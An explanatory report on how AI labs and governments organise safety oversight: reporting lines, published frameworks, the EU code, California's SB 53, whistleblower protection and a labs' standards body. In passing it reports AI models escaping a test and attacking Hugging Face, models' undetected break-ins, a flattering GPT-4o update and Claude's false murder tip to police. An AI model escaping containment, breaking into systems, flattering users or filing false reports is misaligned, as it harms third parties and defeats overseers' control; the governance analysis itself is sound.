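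In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. It also reported that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

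OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

According to both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters if a model is moderately dangerous in several ways at once, because somebody has to put the findings together. The Swiss bank UBS had separate units for the risk that markets would fall and the risk that borrowers would default, and Davies reports that this division made it hard to see related dangers as a whole. UBS merged the units after writing down $37.5 billion.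 OpenAI may avoid this problem if Jain combines her leaders' findings into one judgment, but outsiders can't see whether she does.

OpenAI made these changes within weeks of disclosing that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, and the July memo came before the disclosure.

There is a good case for combining safety with research, because many safety problems begin in training, and the people who can fix them are those who choose the data and reward signals. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, a safety researcher on the training team might have asked what would happen if users' ratings counted for more.

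*Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes a similar choice at banks. Some risk officers wanted to be expert advisers on important business decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. Both roles bring risk staff closer to the business without requiring them to block anything.

The danger of having safety and research teams share a boss is that she can settle a disagreement before anyone above her hears about it. Suppose the safety team wants to delay a model by a month and the research team doesn't. If the teams have separate bosses of equal rank, the dispute goes up to the chief executive. If they share a boss, she may well choose correctly, but the people above her see only a launch date. A research leader also has a reason to lean toward launching, because her reputation comes mainly from the models her teams produce.

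OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power helps only if the committee learns of a concern in time, and the people best placed to report one work several levels below the board.

### How three other companies arrange it

Published policies describe who makes the final decision more clearly than they describe who the safety staff work for.

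Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the officer must tell the board about serious ones. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan was senior enough to be heard, but as Responsible Scaling Officer he had to check research that he helped to lead.

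Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review the response plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder and senior scientist, leads the first council, and the chief operating officer co-chairs the second. A committee is harder for one manager to pressure, but it can also leave nobody clearly to blame for a bad decision.

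Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from 2025, executive officers or people they appoint make the decision after receiving test results and a recommendation. The company's internal auditors and board oversee the process. Microsoft comes closest to the arrangement large banks use, perhaps because it was a large public company with auditors long before it had advanced AI models.

These documents contain little about who sets safety staff's pay, who can cut their budget, or what happens when a manager and an evaluator disagree about a test. The staff's independence depends on those details. The policies are also promises about procedure, and outside reviewers have given these companies' frameworks poor scores.

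### Internal audit and the European code

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that labs should have a separate team of auditors who are independent of senior managers and report directly to the board. The auditors would check whether the lab's testing and safeguards work as its managers say, rather than test models themselves. They could also hear from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, can fall under managers' influence, and may not know enough to spot a bad practice.

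Experiments with experienced auditors don't clearly favor reporting directly to the board. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Norman, Rose and Rose asked 172 internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud at a company. Auditors who would report to the board's audit committee rated the risk lower than those who would report to managers. They felt that reporting a high risk to the committee was more dangerous to them personally. Direct reporting bypasses managers who might soften a finding, but it can also lead auditors to soften the finding themselves.

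A later experiment suggests that the effect of reporting lines depends on auditors' career paths. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 auditors a case in which managers wanted to make a large investment and the audit committee had doubts. In companies that used the audit department to train future managers, auditors who reported to managers judged the risks more as the managers wished. In other companies, the reporting line made no significant difference to risk judgments, but auditors unexpectedly made more favorable recommendations about the investment when they reported to the audit committee.

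These cases were hypothetical, and nobody's job was at risk. Still, the training-ground result has a parallel in AI labs. If the most admired next job for a safety researcher is on the team that builds the models, reporting directly to the board won't remove the incentive to please that team.

Outsiders may trust direct reporting to the top more than the evidence justifies. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed bank lending officers, who expected better protection from fraud when in-house auditors reported only to the audit committee. Such trust gives companies a reason to adopt the structure whether or not it works.

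The European Union included some of these ideas in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, calls for signatories to divide the work of managing severe risks among several people. A board committee or other independent body should oversee this work, and someone such as a head of internal audit should tell the board whether it is effective. At least one senior executive should also support and monitor the work without being responsible for activities that create the risk, such as research and product development.

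OpenAI signed the code, but its new position of vice president of research and safety fits that last provision badly. If Glaese is the executive who monitors the risks, she is also responsible for research that could create them. OpenAI could satisfy the code by assigning the monitoring to someone else, and the code gives companies some room to adapt these arrangements. Anthropic, another signatory, faces the same question if its chief science officer also monitors risk.

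Banks that Dodd-Frank required to appoint risk officers became no safer as a result. A lab could likewise fill every position in the code without giving anyone the power to delay a launch. A regulator could learn more from examples of launches that the monitoring executive changed than from an organization chart.

### When the top is political

The US government's AI testers have recently moved closer to the top. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously.

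Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has had no permanent director for months. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Both could happen, since an official with the power to protect the center's budget can also tell it to withhold findings.

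Among banks, this arrangement most resembles one whose risk officer reports to a chief executive set on growth. President Trump wants the United States to lead in AI and has said he opposes "any form of robust regulation", so a finding that a leading American model is unsafe would be unwelcome. An informal reporting line also leaves no clear record of who asked for what. The center had stopped publishing its test reports by August, so outsiders can't compare its findings from before and after the change.

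## Which other remedies have evidence behind them?

Colleagues can blame a safety team for a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, even if the team reports directly to the board. Other remedies are meant to reduce that blame, or to require every company to take a precaution so that none loses business by doing so.

### Legal protection for following a rule

Safe harbor laws are meant to reduce doctors' legal risk when they depart from custom. These laws let doctors defend themselves in court by showing that they followed an approved guideline.

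Maine tried this with a guideline much like the Canadian neck rule. Under a 1990 law, specialists in four fields chose 19 guidelines, and the state licensing board turned them into regulations that took effect in January 1992. One set out when emergency doctors could skip neck X-rays for a conscious patient with no neck pain or nerve symptoms. A patient's lawyer couldn't use a guideline against a doctor unless the doctor raised it first. More than 400 doctors signed up, but in eight years none used a guideline as a defense in court.

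One reason is that the 19 guidelines together covered no more than 1 or 2% of cases in the state, as a supporter of the project later estimated. Another is that lawyers and insurers decided how to defend each doctor, and the lawyers feared that jurors would think less of a doctor who worked from a checklist. Arkes and colleagues' experiments with computer aids suggest that this fear had some basis.

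In Oregon, researchers reviewed 970 malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and found that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome of three, according to Healthcare Dive. At that rate, a doctor who faces one claim every ten years would see one changed outcome in about 3,200 years of practice.

The figures from Maine and Oregon concern lawsuits, so they don't show whether protection changes how doctors practice, which was the larger aim. If doctors overestimate the danger of a lawsuit, a promise of protection could lead them to order fewer scans even if nobody ever uses it in court. According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, Oregon's planners wanted to prepare a test of whether protection would get clinicians to use state-endorsed guidelines.

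A safe harbor might protect a hospital that switches off a sepsis model after it fails an approved test on the hospital's own patients. If the hospital later missed a case that the model might have caught, it could cite the test. But someone would first have to write a test specific enough to settle a real lawsuit. Nineteen guidelines from well-studied specialties weren't enough in Maine, and AI has far fewer validated rules. If labs could earn protection just by publishing a safety framework, the law would also reward labs that adopted one only on paper. Protection should therefore depend on proof that the lab ran its tests and acted on the results.

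### Judging a decision by what people knew

Organizations can hold people accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) instead of for its results (outcome accountability). Experiments give only partial support for this as a cure for outcome bias.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments comparing outcome accountability with process accountability and found no clear difference overall. In the three experiments with simple tasks, process accountability did better by 0.96 standard deviations, which means a random person from the process group would outperform one from the outcome group about 75% of the time. In the six with complex tasks, such as a forecasting tournament, outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations, so a random person from the outcome group would do better about 63% of the time.

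These averages are not very reliable. Results varied widely even among experiments with similar tasks, and most of the participants were students in laboratories. The review also gives identical group sizes, 207 and 215 people, for two unrelated experiments. This looks like a copying error, and it could have given one experiment too much weight in the averages.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies that suggest why the effect of process accountability depends on the task. Process accountability consistently improved people's judgments when each fact counted separately, as in Burgess's parole tally. It gave no such advantage when the meaning of one fact depended on the others, because it mainly improves step-by-step analysis. Applying a stated rule is more like the parole tally,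 so process accountability should suit people who are supposed to follow one, but it may be less suitable for people who have to interpret an unfamiliar test result.

Process accountability may also encourage people to explore new ways of working. Researchers found this effect in surveys of two groups of employees (361 and 438 people) and an experiment with 211 people. They expected it to be strongest when people were also accountable for their results, and the data broadly supported this. But *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* cites experiments in which accountability for results made people more committed to projects they had already spent money on and less thoughtful about complex questions. However, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out blind spots in the research that favors process accountability.

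Judging the process makes statistical sense when decisions are rare, because there are too few outcomes to judge by. Suppose a manager's choices succeed 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The manager needs about 380 decisions before the margin of error on his record shrinks to five percentage points, the gap between him and the coin. An AI lab releases a handful of major models a year, so its results are weak evidence of whether its launch decisions are good.

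Before each release, a lab could write down the test results, the doubts and the reasons for launching. Months later, someone who doesn't know how the launch went could review the file. For the flattering GPT-4o update, the reviewer would decide whether launching was reasonable despite the testers' doubts. Hiding the outcome should work better than telling the reviewer to ignore it, because in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment even people who thought outcomes shouldn't count were swayed by them.

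### Agreeing in advance what a result will trigger

If an evaluator recommends a delay on her own judgment and no danger ever appears, her colleagues will remember that she held up the launch. She is safer if the chief executive and the product managers agreed months earlier that a certain test result means a delay. She then only has to report the result, and anyone who objects has to argue against a policy that the company's leaders signed.

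Leaders also find it easier to agree to a policy before they know the result. Suppose a lab sees a 10% chance that its next model will fail a test, and failure would lead to a delay costing $100 million. Before the test, the promise to delay has an expected cost of $10 million. After a failure, keeping it costs $100 million. The lab is therefore most tempted to rewrite the policy after a failed test, when the policy requires it to delay.

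The closest experimental evidence comes from the Canadian emergency departments, where doctors agreed as a group to follow a rule before they saw the patients. They still overrode the head rule far more often than the neck rule, so agreeing in advance apparently wasn't enough when doctors distrusted the answer. Hoffman and colleagues found that overrides by hiring managers don't always improve results.

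A lab can also leave a trigger unused. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California law. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, and the framework listed precautions for each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. It rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating in that framework, and still released it. A high rating can call for stronger safeguards instead of a halt, so the release alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke its policy.

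Rewriting a policy doesn't always weaken it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its safety rules after its models escaped from testing. A lab that couldn't change its rules would have to keep its mistakes. A reasonable compromise would let a lab tighten a rule immediately but require it to wait until the next model to loosen one.

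*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a public statement in which critics accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It also relays a New York Times account of Anthropic employees asking whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals carried on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the idea. A promise to stop alone is probably the hardest kind of trigger to keep, because the lab would bear all the losses while its competitors gained.

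### California's first year of compulsory rules

A law can bind all competitors at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state lets companies design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

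In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53, based on the missing risk tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. Without SB 53, the missing tiers would have been only a broken promise. But Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, told Fortune that companies choose the rules, and "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less and to keep the vague wording already common in frameworks.

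The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of two competing labs, each lab gained $30 million by skipping a precaution, whatever its rival did. A fine would have to exceed $30 million to change that choice, or $60 million if the state caught only half of all violations. Labs may well worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, the year's best-known incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stronger bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

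In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to watch for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't count, because filling in a public form doesn't bypass any security.

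SB 53 is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces harm. Compulsory surgical checklists and bank risk officers had disappointing results, which is a reason for caution.

In November 2026, California Governor Newsom released proposals that would take more decisions away from the labs. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan in which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

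California already has some of what this requires. Laws signed in September set up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI and a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The rest needs new legislation, which Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will start working on with legislators in January.

### Protecting people who report problems

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace. They often know things that managers and regulators don't, but like Sialkot's cutters, they may be worse off if they share them. Legal protection is meant to reduce that risk.

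Fewer people qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law than its supporters had planned. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who notices a fault may not know whether she is covered, and that uncertainty alone could keep her quiet. Companies can offer wider protection than the law requires, as Anthropic does with its anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy.

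Whistleblower laws are more useful for findings that managers ignore or soften than for problems no employee has noticed. Nobody at Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins for up to three months, so such a law couldn't have brought them to light sooner. To measure the laws' effect, researchers would need to know how many problems employees see and don't report, and those employees have strong reasons not to tell them.

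### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write some common rules themselves. They had discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work a few days later. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

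*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency and can fine or expel brokers, while the new body would have no government oversight and its enforcement powers were still undecided. The companies had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

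A shared standard could solve the competition problem, but without penalties, each lab would still gain by quietly ignoring it. The labs would also judge their own work. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

Another objection comes from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or wait longer. A shared safety test is easier to defend than an agreed delay, but it can also delay releases if labs must pass it first. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. That exemption might not cover an agreement to slow down.

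Mills also reports criticism that such rules could protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. A required evaluation costing $5 million would take 0.05% of revenue from a lab with $10 billion in sales, but 25% from a start-up with $20 million. The start-up would have good reason to object even if the test were well designed.

Exempting smaller or less advanced developers would reduce this burden but leave gaps. A Chinese account of the plan, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the body wasn't expected to assess Meta or many developers of open-source models at first, but could do so later if their models became capable enough. It also describes fears that open-source developers would be shut out of writing standards that might eventually apply to them.

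### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks remedies, including those from the earlier field experiments, by the strength of evidence that they change what people do or improve results.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Education plus feedback on people's own decisions | 20 randomized trials with doctors | Low-value care fell by 23% |
| Hands-on help with introducing a practice | Randomized trial in Indian textile plants | Productivity rose by 17% in the first year |
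| Paying workers to learn a new method | Randomized trial with 31 Pakistani firms | Adoption rose by 32 percentage points |
| Changing an existing process instead of adding one | Comparison across 73 city trials | Cities adopted nudges in 67% of trials with existing letters and 12% with new ones |
| Putting the rule on the request form | Two cluster randomized trials, as part of a wider campaign | Neck imaging fell, head scans didn't |
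| Process accountability | Nine laboratory experiments | Better on simple tasks, worse on complex ones |
| Direct reporting lines | Comparisons of small groups of banks, experiments with auditors | Mixed |
| Advance triggers, whistleblower protection, published frameworks, industry standards | Individual cases | Effect unknown |
| Safe harbors | Maine's project and Oregon's review of claims | Almost no effect on lawsuits, effect on practice unknown |
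| Compulsory checklists or risk officers, with little check on how they are used | Ontario's hospitals and US banks | No clear benefit |

The remedies near the bottom rank low for different reasons. Researchers found no clear benefit from compulsory checklists or risk officers, while nobody has properly tested advance triggers or whistleblower protection. A lab therefore has more reason to try an advance trigger than to create another senior risk position. Compulsory rules might do better if regulators measured the work itself, as California's proposed independent testing could.

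None of the five best-supported remedies has had a trial at an AI lab, but a lab could try them without waiting for a law. Each product team could get a private report on how many safety findings it has left open and for how long, compared with the teams that fix them fastest. Ivers and colleagues' review suggests adding a specific plan for the next quarter. The launch form could require a named manager to explain any failed test. Doctors in the head-scan trial could easily get around their form, so someone must also have the power to refuse the launch.

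For deployers, hands-on help may matter most, especially at independent hospitals that lack skilled staff to test their predictive models. A state or hospital association could send analysts to run the first tests on each hospital's records and teach the staff to repeat them. The analysts should train several people at each hospital so that testing doesn't lapse when one person leaves, as some practices did in the Indian mills.
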